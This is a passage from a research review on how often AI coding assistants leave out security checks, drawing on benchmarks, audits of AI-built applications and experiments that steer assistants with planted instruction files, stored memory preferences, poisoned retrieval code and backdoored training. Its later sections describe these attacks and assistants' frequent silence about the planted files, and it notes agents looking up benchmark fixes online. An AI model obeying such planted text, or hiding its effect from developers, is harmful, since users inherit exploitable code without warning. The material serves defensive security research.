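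Rashidi also collected human answers to the same tasks from the question-and-answer site Stack Overflow. Only one of six used a strong password hash, and none of eight upload handlers limited file size. These results show that both omissions were common in human code, but many such answers are years old and may predate current advice, so they are weak evidence of how today's programmers would do.

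### Defences that the request leaves out

Three tasks from *Last Secure Code Benchmark* show where assistants remember a defence and where they don't.

The first concerns libheif, a library for reading image files. The code had to follow a list of references that might be empty, and reading from an empty list crashes the program. Five of the six models handled the empty list. The check takes one line, and careful programmers habitually include it in such loops.

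In another task, the assistant had to write a service that connects storage devices by running a system command. Four models passed the user's values to the command as a list of separate arguments, which prevents an attacker from adding a second command. Claude Fable 5 gave that reason in a comment, although the request hadn't mentioned it. The other two models put the values into one line of text for the command interpreter, which allowed the attack.

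The third task came from LocalAI, an application that runs AI models. The code had to fetch whatever a user's link pointed to, including files on the server's disk. The official fix adds a check that the file is inside the folder for models. None of the six models included this check, so a user could read the server's password file. GPT-5.6-Sol tested its version before submitting it, but only with files from the permitted folder.

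The team concludes that assistants secure code as a by-product of writing it well, and seldom by considering how someone might misuse it. The ownership check on an invoice requires considering misuse, because the endpoint's code has access to both the owner and the user, but nothing in it indicates that invoices are private.

This explains part of the disagreement with the CWEval results. The CWEval tasks are short, and some state the policy outright. For example, one task is to write a function that allows redirects only within a given website. The assistant already knows the rule, so the remaining difficulty is enforcing it correctly.

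Task length seems to matter less. In *Last Secure Code Benchmark*, the typical function task involved 94 lines and the typical project task 2,480, but the models' success at writing working, secure code did not fall consistently as tasks got longer. GPT-5.6-Sol did better on whole projects than on single functions. A likely reason is that an assistant filling a gap in existing code follows the surrounding structure, which the original developer built for a version without the check.

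Memorisation may also raise the rates. The experts who read the failed attempts found that GPT-5.6-Sol and Claude Fable 5 often reproduced the public project's original code, including its vulnerability. The Java tasks were based on flaws in private companies' code, which the models are unlikely to have memorised. The team also ranked the public vulnerabilities by difficulty and kept the hardest, but did not do this for the Java ones. Even so, the models produced working, secure code in only 18% of the Java tasks, compared with 21% overall, so neither memorisation nor the selection of hard cases can fully explain the results.

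Wang and colleagues looked for the cause in records of the assistants' work. They compared Qwen 3.5 35B with the more secure GPT-5.6-Sol on SusVibes tasks for which both had written working code. Qwen was less than half as likely to plan or test for the security risk that the request didn't mention. Among GPT-5.6-Sol's working programs, planning and testing for that risk correlated only modestly with passing the security tests (0.29 for planning and 0.20 for testing). Writing the relevant defence into the code correlated more strongly (0.47), but that is nearly the same thing as being secure.

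Lack of knowledge is at most part of the problem. In *Broken by Default*, Blain and Noiseux (2026) asked five models to review 89 flawed programs that the models themselves had written, and the models found the vulnerability in 70. Every program was faulty, so a model that flagged all of them would have scored perfectly. Still, the result suggests that models can often recognise flaws that they leave when writing code.

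### Reminders to write secure code

If models know about a defence and don't apply it, a reminder should help. *Last Secure Code Benchmark* repeated all 450 tasks with four models, with one added sentence asking for code free of plausible vulnerabilities. The share of programs that both worked and were secure rose from 24.7% to 46.2% for GPT-5.6-Sol, from 21.3% to 38.2% for GLM-5.3 and from 22.0% to 37.6% for Qwen3.8-Max. DeepSeek-V4-Pro gained only about one percentage point. The share of programs that worked, whether or not they were secure, changed by less than four points for every model.

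The three models that improved reached success rates of about 50% for memory safety, file paths and deserialisation (turning stored text back into program objects), but stayed near zero for policies about which data to withhold and which addresses the server may contact. A general request for security seems to prompt assistants to apply defences they associate with the code at hand, but it doesn't specify what the application's owner wants to keep private.

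A similar instruction had a different effect on Claude Code in the CWEval study. The share of working, secure programs rose only from 86.7% to 87.9%, but sessions that ended in a working program with a security hole fell from 18 to 2, while those that ended in a broken program rose from 14 to 27. The instruction removed most of the hidden flaws but led to more visible failures, which a developer is more likely to notice and send back.

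Older models improved less when told to write secure code. Blain and Noiseux reran 50 prompts on five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with an added instruction to follow security best practice. The share of flagged programs fell from 64.8% to 60.8%, or ten fewer programs out of 250. Memory allocation, where the code must check that a requested size is sensible, hardly improved.

Longer guidance can also make code work less well. Dhuri repeated the small web application tests with a 278-word instruction file that included rules on database queries, passwords and input validation. The original applications had no confirmed bugs for the file to remove. Three of the assistants scored about as well as before on hidden functional tests, but Codex CLI's score fell from 99.0% to 67.7%. It had applied a rule about safely repeating payments to requests that had nothing to do with payments.

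Tests used to estimate a base rate therefore have to include any security guidance the project already gives its assistants. A sensible reminder would make a missing bounds check less likely, but would barely change the likelihood of a missing rule about private data.

### Rates by type of check

The table groups the results by what the missing defence should have done. The second column shows how many working programs the attack succeeded against in *Last Secure Code Benchmark*, with the number of underlying vulnerabilities in brackets. The last column gives a judgement on whether assistants leave the check out often enough to support the first premise of the deniability claim.

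| Type of check | Working programs that fell to the attack | Other measurements | Is the base rate high? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard defence that the task names, such as password hashing | Not measured separately | Rashidi: no program lacked a strong password hash, and 5% did not verify a login token's signature | No |
| Keeping user text separate from a database query | 76% (8) | Rashidi: 12% lacked it; Dhuri: no real bugs | Only in difficult code |
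| Bounds, null and similar memory checks | 56% (24) | Blain and Noiseux: 67% flagged for memory allocation, older models | Yes, roughly half |
| Running system commands without letting users add their own | 62% (12) | Rashidi: 42% used the risky method | Yes |
| Keeping file paths inside a permitted folder | 74% (18) | Rashidi: of 12 programs that serve files by name, 33% lacked a safe way of joining paths and 42% showed a risky pattern | Yes |
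| Input validation | 82% (15) | Rashidi: 59% of upload handlers had no size limit | Yes |
| Access checks | 80% (24) | None | Probably, on thin evidence |
| Limiting which addresses the server may contact | 97% (7) | Rashidi: 67% had no list of permitted hosts | Yes |
| Withholding private data from a response | 99% (8) | None | Yes |

The results in the row for database queries are the least clear-cut. In simple programs, models nearly always use the standard defence, a placeholder that keeps the user's value separate from the command. But a placeholder can't stand in for a column name, such as the one a user wants to sort by, so the program has to check the name against a list. The database flaws that survive in real projects are probably often in places like this, where the familiar library call isn't enough.

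The 80% figure for access checks is the most relevant to the invoice example, but it is less certain than it looks. Although it comes from more than 390 working programs, these are repeated attempts at tasks based on 24 vulnerabilities, only seven of which are ownership flaws. Six of those seven are in the private Java set. If assistants are as consistent across attempts at the same task as Claude Code was in the CWEval study, the ownership results amount to little more than seven independent observations. It is plausible that assistants often leave out ownership checks, but an investigator couldn't assume that the 80% rate applies to an ordinary invoice endpoint.

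### How the choice of tasks and tests affects the rates

All these benchmarks concentrate on code where a security flaw is possible. This is appropriate for a base rate, because a check can only be missing where the code needs it. However, using places where developers had already made the mistake distorts the rate. The original human programmers failed on all 150 vulnerabilities in *Last Secure Code Benchmark*, because the collection was built from their mistakes. Code that experienced developers got wrong is probably harder than average, so the assistants' 76% is likely to be higher than their rate on everyday work. The benchmark also can't show whether assistants are worse than people.

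The measured rate can depend as much on the counting method as on the code. Blain and Noiseux, who founded the security company Cobalt AI, used the company's analyser on 3,500 programs from seven older models and flagged 55.8%. In a set of 250 programs, the analyser flagged 64.8%, while two widely used scanners, Semgrep and Bandit, together flagged 7.6%. An investigator who relied on the scanners would estimate a base rate less than an eighth of the rate from the company's analyser.

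Both figures need qualification. Scanners look for known patterns and can fail to detect that a check is missing. The company's analyser uses a solver, a program that searches for an input that breaks a stated rule, and it found such an input for about 30% of the 3,500 programs. The analyser's other flags were based only on patterns. It often flagged code that reserves memory for n numbers without checking that n is small enough. The solver treats the calculation as 32-bit arithmetic, in which a huge n can make the result wrap round to a small number. On a modern 64-bit machine, the same line may never overflow, and whether an attacker can choose n depends on the rest of the program.

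Attack tests avoid many false alarms because an attack on the running program either succeeds or fails. But they cover only the attacks someone thought to write. A program that passes may have another flaw, so the tests can accurately measure how often a particular check is missing while underestimating how often programs have any flaw.

Assistants can also look up a benchmark's answers online. Wang and colleagues had to forbid this after noticing that agents working on SusVibes frequently searched for the original fix. A benchmark that allows such searches would make assistants look more careful than they are with new code, which has no published fix.

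Most of the tests also give each model only one attempt per task. *Last Secure Code Benchmark* can therefore show that a model failed most ownership tasks, but not whether it would fail a particular task every time or half the time. Al Mamun and Uddin ran five sessions per task, which gives a better estimate of the rate an investigator needs, but five sessions can't distinguish a 2% omission rate from zero.

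Measured rates also go out of date quickly. A well-known 2021 test of GitHub Copilot found vulnerabilities in about 40% of its suggestions across 89 scenarios, but the product no longer exists in that form. Retraining can change the rate even within a single model family. When Wang and colleagues trained Qwen 3.5 35B with hints about security, the share of its working web back ends that had a vulnerability fell from 45% to 30%.

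## Missing checks in software built with AI

Benchmarks test code in places where researchers already expect a flaw. Security firms and academics have also examined whole applications written with AI, some of them in public use. These studies show which checks are missing when researchers haven't decided in advance where to look.

### Applications built for testing

The security firm Theori had five models from Anthropic and OpenAI write 27 small applications. The models built some from a careful specification for a link shortener and others from a casual request for a simple message board. Theori also examined one large application, a discussion-board system that AI had rewritten from an older version to make it more secure. The results appear in *The Top Security Vulnerabilities Generated by AI Code*, published under the name of Theori's scanning product, Xint.

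The scanner produced 8,827 raw detections, or 513 after it merged duplicates. Theori confirmed 434 of these as real flaws. The report is inconsistent about what confirmation involved, describing the flaws as proven exploitable but also saying that nobody ran them as live exploits. The safest reading is that reviewers checked each flaw against the source code.

In the small applications, the models consistently added simple ownership checks, such as stopping a user from editing someone else's post. Access-control flaws made up 22 of the 196 findings there (11%), compared with 66 of 238 (28%) in the large system. In one typical failure, a person who managed one board could also edit another. Theori hypothesizes that a large application needs the same access rule at hundreds of endpoints and the assistant misses a few. Theori's chief technology officer, Andrew Wesie, said in Help Net Security's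 *The AI code vulnerabilities that grow with your app* (2026) that models still struggle with flaws that require an understanding of the whole system.

These percentages are shares of all the flaws found, not base rates. The share of access-control flaws would rise if other flaws became rarer, even if the assistant omitted no more access checks than before. Calculating a base rate would require the number of endpoints that needed a check, which Theori doesn't give. The large system is a single application with a long history, so its size is only one possible reason for the difference.

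Injection flaws, in which a program treats a user's text as a command or as part of a web page, accounted for 3 findings in the small applications and 41 in the large system. Theori reports that these flaws barely appeared, which is true only of the small applications.

A December 2025 test by Tenzai, another security firm, provides better evidence about base rates because every agent built the same things. Five agents (Cursor, Claude Code, OpenAI Codex, Replit and Devin) each wrote a shop, a forum and a file server from identical requests. The requests described only the required functions and gave no security guidelines, according to the researchers' summary in the programme of AppSec Day Israel (2026). None of the 15 applications had proper protection against cross-site request forgery, in which a malicious web page makes a visitor's browser send a request to another site where the visitor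 is logged in. The browser attaches the login automatically, so the other site accepts the request as genuine. The researchers wrote that in almost all cases the agents "didn't even try" to implement such defences, rather than implementing them badly.

A third firm, DryRun Security, had Claude Code, Codex and Gemini each build a family allergy tracker and an online racing game, again without security guidance. Help Net Security's *AI coding agents keep repeating decade-old security mistakes* (2026) reports that 26 of the 30 sets of changes the agents submitted contained at least one vulnerability.

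The table lists defences that were missing from most or all of the applications that needed them. The Tenzai figures come from @IT's *5大コーディングエージェントの比較で分かった「バイブコーディング」の落とし穴* (2026), a detailed Japanese account of the test.

| Missing defence | Test | How often it was missing |
|---|---|---|
| Protection against cross-site request forgery | Tenzai | 15 of 15 applications |
| Limit on repeated login attempts | Tenzai | 14 of 15 applications |
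| Restriction on which addresses a link preview may fetch | Tenzai | 5 of 5 agents |
| Rejection of negative order quantities | Tenzai | 4 of 5 agents |
| Rejection of negative product prices | Tenzai | 3 of 5 agents |
| Login check on the game's live connection | DryRun | 3 of 3 agents |
| Working limit on the number of requests | DryRun | Every application |

The fourth row is the same mistake as in MITRE's shop example.

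If each application counts as an independent trial, fifteen failures out of fifteen are compatible with a true failure rate as low as 82%. Even at that rate, the likelihood ratio of a missing defence against request forgery could not exceed about 1.2, so an attacker who caused this omission in a similar application would leave almost no evidence in the code. But the attacker would also gain very little, since the agents usually omitted the defence anyway.

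### Ordinary mistakes that look deliberate

Some of the flaws look more suspicious than a missing check because the agents wrote a defence but didn't fully apply it. In DryRun's test, every agent wrote a component to limit the number of requests, but none connected it to the application. The agents also wrote a correct login check for ordinary requests to the game but left it off the connection that stays open during play. Agents from three companies made these mistakes without any interference, but a reviewer who found either flaw in a single project might suspect that someone had disconnected a working defence.

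Tenzai found ownership checks that covered only some users. In the shop that Codex built, customers could see only their own orders, but the code skipped the check for every other role, so a seller could see everyone's orders. Claude Code wrote a deletion endpoint that checked ownership only if the user had logged in, so anyone who hadn't could delete without a check. Both programs included an ownership rule, so forgetting about ownership is a poor explanation for the gaps. The gaps were still accidental, and according to the researchers, complex authorization went wrong despite clear and detailed guidance in the requests.

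Hard-coded secrets also weaken the deniability claim, because they are flaws that agents insert rather than checks they leave out. A web application typically uses a secret that only the server should know to sign the token that keeps a user logged in. In DryRun's game, all three agents supplied a fixed fallback value for this secret. Anyone who learns the value can forge a login for any user, much as they could with a planted bypass. Of the 23 critical flaws in Theori's small applications, 11 involved weak password storage or secrets that were fixed, default or predictable. Theori hypothesizes that models copy them from introductory examples.

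The premise that assistants rarely insert malicious-looking code by accident is therefore false for default secrets, so an attacker could plant one and credibly claim it was an accident. The premise may still be true of bypasses like the one in the invoice endpoint, which none of these tests counted.

### Applications in public use

In the three firms' tests, the builders knew what they had asked for. Researchers who study software made by strangers usually don't.

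Deng, Fan and Meng (2026), in *Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications*, searched GitHub for projects with traces of Claude Code or Lovable, a service that builds websites from descriptions. They kept those in which AI had made the first commit (a recorded change to a project's files) and had written at least 90% of all commits and lines. This left 9,041 applications, of which 984 were web applications that anyone could visit. The team took a random sample of 200 and had AI agents audit each one four times, which produced 11,150 reports. They then merged duplicates, tested whether the flaws were exploitable and reviewed the remaining reports by hand. This left 1,186 vulnerabilities, about six per application, and 91% of the sampled applications had at least one.

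The most common problems were broken access control, injection and faulty authentication. Injection was a problem in deployed software, as in Theori's large system, even though the firms' small builds had little of it. An access-control flaw in one of the applications, a healthcare provider's platform, exposed a large amount of customer information.

Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, is a well-documented case of missing access rules. Its founder had announced that AI wrote all the code. The site stored its data with Supabase, a database service that gives each project a key that web pages can safely reveal if the owner has set rules for which rows of data each visitor may read or change. In *Hacking Moltbook*, the security firm Wiz reports that its researchers found the key within minutes and that the rules were missing. Anyone with the key could read and alter the entire database,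 which held 4,060 private conversations, about 35,000 email addresses, and 1.5 million access tokens, each of which gave control of an agent's account.

Wiz contacted Moltbook on the evening of 31 January 2026, and the last fix was in place a little over three hours later. The first repairs stopped outsiders from reading sensitive tables but still let them change public posts.

Wiz attributes the failure to a single setting and remarks that AI tools don't yet work out access controls for the developer. That is a reasonable guess, but the researchers examined the site by browsing it as ordinary users would. They could tell that the rules were missing, but not whether the assistant had left them out by mistake, the founder had declined them, or text in the project had advised against them.

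Missing row-level access rules were already a known problem by then. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-48757* (2025), a vulnerability record from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, covers sites generated by Lovable whose rules were too weak to keep strangers out. Lovable disputes the record, arguing that each customer accepts responsibility for protecting their own data. This is a disagreement about who should have supplied the rules, and the record doesn't include the reason particular sites lacked them.

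### The Vibe Security Radar

Vibe Security Radar, a project at the Georgia Tech university in the United States, starts from published vulnerabilities and works back to the tool that wrote the code. It proceeds roughly as follows:

1. It collects security advisories from public databases and looks for the commit that fixed each flaw.
2. It uses git blame, a command that shows which commit last changed each line, to trace the faulty code to the commit that introduced it.
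3. It searches that commit for marks left by any of 40 AI tools, such as a line naming the tool as co-author or a bot's email address.
4. A language model works out the flaw's root cause from the fix, then judges whether the marked commit really introduced it.

With this method, the project counted 6 new vulnerabilities caused by AI-written code in January 2026, 15 in February and at least 35 in March, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Security Researchers Sound the Alarm on Vulnerabilities in AI-Generated Code*. March is the latest month with a published count, and that count is incomplete. The project's dashboard, Georgia Tech SSLab's *Vibe Security Radar*, lists 78 vulnerabilities for the period from 1 May 2025 to 24 March 2026, 43 of them rated critical or high. Panorama's *Vibe Coding*, an Italian magazine article written after mid-July, still gave 24 March as the end of the public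 data.

More use of AI, more tools that sign their commits or more reporting by security researchers could each explain the steep rise, so it doesn't show that assistants became more error-prone. A single project can also have a large effect, since five of the ten most recent entries on the dashboard concern one program, OpenClaw.

The total is certainly too low. The project had scanned 46,831 advisories but could trace a fix for only 24% of them, and flaws in closed software are mostly out of reach. The method also misses AI tools that leave no mark in the commit or whose mark somebody has removed. Hanqing Zhao of the project told The Register (*Using AI to code does not mean your code is more secure*) that OpenClaw has more than 300 advisories and appears to be largely AI-written, but most of the traces are gone and the team could confirm only about 20 cases. Zhao stressed that the team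 couldn't detect AI in the remaining cases in the database, which doesn't show that a person wrote the code.

Marks of AI authorship can also mislead when they are present. *Agents on the Patch Path* (2026), a study of AI-written security fixes, points out that authors supply a commit's details themselves and that a tool can have the same name as a person.

Omissions make the second step harder because git blame can only trace lines that exist. If the fix only adds a check, the search has to start from neighbouring code, which may come from a different commit. The Radar still lists omissions. In one program that it links to Claude Code, a stranger could become an administrator by registering a passkey, a type of login credential, without logging in first. In OpenClaw, an empty list of permitted users let everyone in.

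Each entry names a tool and describes a flaw. The method does not cover the developer's request or the instruction files that the assistant had read, so if a planted instruction had caused the open list in OpenClaw, the entry would be the same.

### Confirmed cases of induced omissions

None of these studies reports a confirmed case of an induced omission in real software, and they were poorly suited to finding one. Theori, Tenzai and DryRun studied applications built for testing, with no attacker known to be involved. Wiz saw only the finished site, and the Radar works from commits. Deng and colleagues investigated causes and traced their 1,186 vulnerabilities to limitations in the agents' memory, objectives and knowledge, but their scheme has no separate category for flaws caused by planted instructions. Infosecurity Magazine gives a hypothetical example in which an attacker hides an instruction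 in a shared codebase so that the assistant doesn't sanitize user input.

Researchers could therefore have counted some induced omissions in deployed software as accidents, which would slightly inflate a base rate taken from that software. In the earlier example, where 100 of 10,000 invoice endpoints came from planted instructions, someone who counted all the missing checks would get a rate of 13.87% instead of 13%, and would put the highest likelihood ratio at 7.2 instead of 7.7. The error becomes serious only if planted instructions are common.

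A thorough search that found no confirmed cases would not by itself show how common they are, because the number of known cases depends on both how many exist and how often someone recognises one. Suppose investigators recognise one induced omission in ten. If 100 existed, the chance of missing them all would be about 1 in 38,000, so finding none would be strong evidence that there are far fewer than 100. If investigators recognise only one in a thousand, they would have a 90% chance of missing all 100, and even with 1,000 cases they would have a 37% chance of finding none.

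Nobody has measured how often developers recognize an induced omission as an attack. They probably seldom do, because a developer who finds a missing check can fix it in minutes and has little reason to ask where the mistake came from. Developers would probably recognize an inserted bypass containing a stranger's email address much more often, so a lack of known cases would be better evidence of rarity for bypasses than for omissions.

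## Experiments that steer an assistant toward leaving checks out

In deployed software, nobody can be sure which missing checks were deliberate. Researchers who plant an instruction know which sessions contained it and can run the same task without it. Their experiments can therefore test two parts of the deniability claim: whether the instruction makes an assistant leave out checks, and whether the resulting flaws differ from ordinary mistakes.

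### Thirty-six tasks with and without a planted file

The closest test of an instruction file comes from Santos de Moura and colleagues at Ruhr University Bochum, who reported their first results in October 2026. They used SecRepoBench, a set of 318 tasks from 27 C and C++ projects. Each task removes a piece of code that once contained a security flaw and asks the assistant to write it again. To limit cost, the team kept only projects whose tasks had finished within five minutes in a trial run. They then drew three tasks for each of 12 weakness classes, 36 in all.

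Three combinations of assistant and model attempted the tasks: Claude Code with Sonnet 5.5, OpenCode with Qwen 3.8 27B, and OpenCode with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. Each made one attempt without an instruction file and one with each of two malicious files.

For each weakness class, the team wrote a milder and a more forceful version of its advice that internal code should leave validation to the component that lets the data in. The milder version, at about 400 words, gave this as a qualified recommendation. In the forceful version, at 600 to 700 words, the team insisted on the rule, cited performance as a reason for it, and treated passing the tests as the only measure of correct code.

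The team counted code as secure if it compiled and an input that had crashed the original faulty program no longer triggered an error. They used the projects' own tests to check whether the code worked. Rerunning the crashing input works well for finding missing bounds checks and null checks, but it could not have revealed a missing access check, because a program that shows a customer someone else's invoice doesn't crash.

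The files had no consistent effect. The share of secure code changed by −8 to +6 percentage points, and four of the six changes were increases. Each change amounts to at most three tasks, and it would take six to rule out chance. The share of working code stayed between 80% and 92%.

Many results on individual tasks changed in ways these totals don't show. The study produced 204 pairs of attempts at the same task by the same assistant, one with a malicious file and one without. (The Qwen comparisons cover only 30 tasks because six had no result, mostly because time ran out.) In 30 pairs, only one attempt was secure, and in half of those it was the attempt with the file.

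### Two explanations for the even split

Of the 30 insecure programs from those pairs, half were written with a malicious file present and half without one. A reviewer who did not know where each program came from could not use the flaw to guess which were which. The likelihood ratio among these programs is 1, as the deniability claim predicts for a single program.

The split would look the same if the assistants had ignored the files. Two attempts by an assistant under identical conditions sometimes disagree, and over many tasks the disagreements fall about equally in both directions. In that case, all 30 flaws were accidents and the study had no induced omissions to compare them with, so it showed only that accidents resemble each other.

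The files may also have caused some omissions and prevented others. A file that discusses bounds checks at length could remind an assistant to include them, or make it suspicious enough to add more. One attempt per condition is too few to distinguish this possibility from the other two.

The even split rules out a large average effect. A rough calculation that accounts for each attempt without a file appearing in two pairs gives a 95% range of about six percentage points in either direction. The experiment could therefore have missed a file that turned one task in twenty from secure to insecure, but not one that did so in a quarter of tasks.

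Two missing controls make the result harder to interpret. The team never ran the same task twice without a file, so the study doesn't show how often each assistant's results differ between identical runs. They also had no harmless file for comparison. Even a harmless file can change an assistant's work: Dhuri found that sensible rules cut Codex CLI's functional score by more than 30 points. Santos de Moura and colleagues plan to add a benign file and run every task at least three times.

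The setup also favoured the attacker because the malicious file was the only guidance in the project, and the team had refined it during the trial run. Real projects often have instruction files that many people have edited, so one piece of bad advice would compete with other guidance.

Even if the effect were proven, part of the second premise would remain untested, because the team compared test results and not how the code looked. Programs written with the file might have fewer comments, or lack several kinds of check at once. To test for such differences, reviewers would have to try sorting the programs by whether the file was used.

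### What the assistants disclosed

In the Rules File Backdoor demonstration, the assistants added a malicious script without mentioning it. To see whether the assistants they tested were equally silent, Santos de Moura and colleagues searched each session's final message, which the developer reads, and its reasoning, the text a model generates while working towards an answer. They checked by hand every passage that seemed to allege an attack, but the search could miss paraphrases, so the counts are minimums.

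Claude Code named CLAUDE.md in about two thirds of its final messages. In one task that risked writing outside a block of memory, it explained that it had added no extra null or bounds checks because of an instruction in CLAUDE.md. It also warned that malformed input could still cause a null pointer error. Its code was insecure, although it had written secure code for the same task without the file.

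This is the study's clearest candidate for an induced omission. Anyone who read the message would have known about both the file and the weakness. It isn't proof, because each condition had only one attempt. The team also cites earlier research showing that models' explanations are unreliable evidence of what drives their output.

With OpenCode, both models' final messages rarely mentioned the file, although their reasoning mentioned it far more often. DeepSeek's reasoning described the forceful version as an attack in a third of its sessions, but never described the milder version that way. The stronger wording therefore raised more suspicion without making the code measurably less secure. Claude Code's records never described the file as an attack, but they contained only summaries of its reasoning.

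Recognising the attack did not reliably protect the code. In 18 sessions, the assistant described the file as an attack in its reasoning. Three of these sessions produced insecure code where the attempt without a file had produced secure code, and two did the reverse. In one of the three, DeepSeek wrote in its reasoning that the file was an attempt to obtain unsafe code and that it should disregard the file, but its finished code was still insecure. The simplest explanation is that an assistant that rejects an instruction to leave out a check can still leave it out by mistake, as it sometimes does without any such instruction.

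Only 4 of the 18 sessions named the file in the final message. In the other 14, the developer would have seen a normal report on a finished task, while the warning remained in a record that developers seldom read. These records can become evidence in an investigation if somebody keeps them.

The same malicious advice usually appeared in Claude Code's report to the developer and almost never in OpenCode's. The risk of disclosure therefore depends on which assistant the developer uses, and an attacker who plants a file in a public project can't know which one will read it.

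### Preferences stored in a chat assistant's memory

*Insecure Coding Preferences in Long-Term Memory* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) found much larger effects. Long-term memory is a feature of chat assistants that stores notes about a user and retrieves them in later conversations. It is separate from the memory files in a repository.

The July study by Chen and colleagues involved no attacker. They imagined a developer who, while debugging, asks the assistant to remember a convenient but unsafe habit, such as skipping the check that confirms a server's identity. The saved instruction then affects later work, when the developer may have forgotten it. A GitHub search for text combining such preferences, unsafe settings and debugging returned about 24,300 results. They treat this number as a sign that the scenario is plausible, not as a count of real cases.

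The researchers tested four assistants: ChatGPT (running GPT-4o), Gemini (2.5 Flash), Qwen (3.5 Plus) and Grok (4.2). They used 194 short tasks, 100 in Python and the rest in C, C++, Go and JavaScript. For each task, they took a known insecure solution, identified the pattern that made it insecure, and stored a preference for that pattern. They then requested the code three times in separate sessions, deleted the preference, and compared the results with three attempts made with memory switched off.

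The vulnerability rate rose for every assistant in every language. The smallest rise was 2.7 percentage points, for Qwen in Python, and the largest was 50.3, for Qwen in Go. These figures average the chances of finding at least one flawed program in one, two and three attempts, so they differ slightly from the rates for single programs. For single programs in Go, Qwen's rate rose from 43.9% to 96.5%.

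Many of the resulting flaws come from unsafe functions present in the code and are not strictly omissions. A preference might name an outdated method of scrambling data or a function that runs whatever text a user supplies. Anyone reading the finished program can see the unsafe function by name.

The stored preferences also led the assistants to produce types of flaw they otherwise avoided. In the Python tasks, which covered 45 types of weakness, each assistant produced 31 types without a stored preference and between 36 and 39 with one. Most of the additional types involved encryption or the checks that confirm a server's identity. Flaws this unusual are harder to explain as ordinary mistakes than common ones are.

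Few of the answers alerted the user. Chen and colleagues read 300 Python answers per condition from ChatGPT and Gemini, with these results:

| Measure | ChatGPT, no preference | ChatGPT, stored preference | Gemini, no preference | Gemini, stored preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers with vulnerable code | 53.0% | 64.0% | 55.0% | 70.3% |
| Vulnerable answers with a warning | 22.0% | 27.6% | 13.9% | 15.2% |
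| Answers that mention the preference | 0% | 2.3% | 0% | 10.3% |

The team emphasises that warnings increased by less than vulnerabilities did, with a gap of 5.4 points for ChatGPT and 14.0 for Gemini. This gap is hard to interpret because warnings are measured as a share of vulnerable answers and vulnerabilities as a share of all answers. The number of vulnerable answers without a warning is clearer. It rose from about 124 to 139 out of 300 for ChatGPT, and from about 142 to 179 for Gemini.

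The assistants disclosed far more when the same preference was part of the user's request. More than half of the answers mentioned it, and 67.4% of ChatGPT's vulnerable answers and 57.5% of Gemini's contained a warning. The vulnerability rate still rose, by 8.3 points for ChatGPT and 7.0 for Gemini. Where the preference was placed therefore affected disclosure much more than it affected the code. This may partly explain why Claude Code, which passes its instruction file to the model as a user message, so often named that file, but the two studies tested different models.

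Adding up to 14 harmless preferences also did not weaken a stored preference's effect on ChatGPT. When the researchers stored a different preference from the same template, both ChatGPT and Gemini kept the old one as well. ChatGPT replaced the old preference only when the new one directly contradicted it. Gemini kept both even then, but its code returned to roughly the normal vulnerability rate. One forgotten remark could therefore affect many later pieces of code, and an investigator who found the same flaw throughout a project would have evidence of a common cause but not of malice.

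### Filters for stored preferences

Chen and colleagues tested a filter that asks a model whether a preference could lead to insecure code before storing that preference in memory. The GPT-4o version caught all 29 preferences it was given, taking 1.5 seconds on average, and the Gemini 2.5 Flash version caught all 28, taking 2.9 seconds. Because the filter kept the preferences out of memory, the assistants' code returned to its normal vulnerability rate.

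The filters' perfect score, 57 out of 57, is compatible with a true miss rate of up to about 5%. The test included only risky preferences, so it doesn't show how often the filters would reject harmless ones. More importantly, the preferences named unsafe practices outright. Advice about which component should validate data would be a harder test, because a filter would have to distinguish a malicious file from one that expresses a sincere engineering opinion.

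Asking for secure code worked less well than filtering. On the tasks where a preference had caused the flaw, a general reminder to write secure code reduced the average vulnerability rate from about 54% to between 20% and 34%, depending on the assistant and whether the reminder was in the request or in memory. With the reminder in the request, ChatGPT's average success rate on functional tests fell by 15.9 points.

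### Why the two studies disagree

Part of the disagreement comes from the number of attempts. In Python, the stored preferences raised the vulnerability rate by 2.7 to 13.8 percentage points. Even the largest rise would amount to only about five of the 36 Bochum tasks, fewer than the six that Santos de Moura and colleagues needed to detect an effect in one comparison. Their 204 pairs together provide a stricter test. The range of about six points is compatible with the Python rises for Qwen (2.7) and Grok (4.7), but not Gemini (11.3) and ChatGPT (13.8).

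In C, a language that both studies used, a stored preference raised Qwen's average vulnerability rate from 38.3% to 74.3% and Grok's from 49.4% to 89.3%. An effect of that size would have changed 13 or 14 of the 36 Bochum tasks, so sample size can't explain the C results.

The remaining difference is probably due mainly to how explicit the text was. Chen and colleagues stored a preference for the exact pattern that had made a solution to the same task insecure, so the assistant only had to apply it. The Bochum files stated a general principle and listed types of check to avoid, but they did not name the function to be written. An assistant could accept that validation belongs where data enters a program and still include checks because it concluded that the code it was writing was such a place.

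Task size supports the same conclusion. In a short, self-contained task, the assistant may have only the request and a stored preference to guide it. In a real project, it can also read the surrounding code, which may contain many of the checks that the malicious file discourages. It can also compile and test its work, although ordinary tests seldom reveal a missing security check.

Differences between models are harder to assess because the studies had no model in common. Chen and colleagues tested the older models, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, in the summer of 2025. Qwen 3.5 Plus and Grok 4.2, tested in the spring of 2026, showed much larger rises in C, so newer models were not generally more resistant. The Bochum team used still more recent models, which may have been better at resisting bad advice.

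Neither study varied these factors one at a time. A direct test would be to rerun the Bochum tasks on the same models, naming the exact check to omit and repeating each task many times. If omissions then became common, the explicit instruction would be the likely cause. If they remained rare, task size or choice of model would be a better explanation.

### Poisoned context and training data

Several other groups have produced vulnerable code more reliably, by using more explicit instructions or by corrupting other material that a model depends on:

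- Munir, Quinzan and Roberts (2026), in *Hidden in the Comments*, found vulnerable code in 77.4% to 92.3% of outputs when the surrounding code contained explicit insecure instructions, compared with 1.7% to 5.1% on a different set of ordinary tasks.
- Gadey, Marey and Dmitrienko (2026), in *CodePoisonRAG*, poisoned the reference code that a model retrieves and obtained the intended flaw in 80% to 93% of 85 cases, or 40% to 71% with a defence in place.
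- Tran, Boshmaf and colleagues (2026), in *Poison with Style*, poisoned a model's training so that it left out input validation in 90.9% of relevant real-world scripts when a trigger was present and 5.8% when it was absent, compared with 3.4% for the original model.
- Ryu, Chung and colleagues (2026), in *Beware EviLLM*, tampered with the way users reach ChatGPT, and 17 of 21 participants in their two experiments failed to notice the resulting flaws.

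The last result shows that the flaws were easy to miss, but not that people who found them would take them for accidents.

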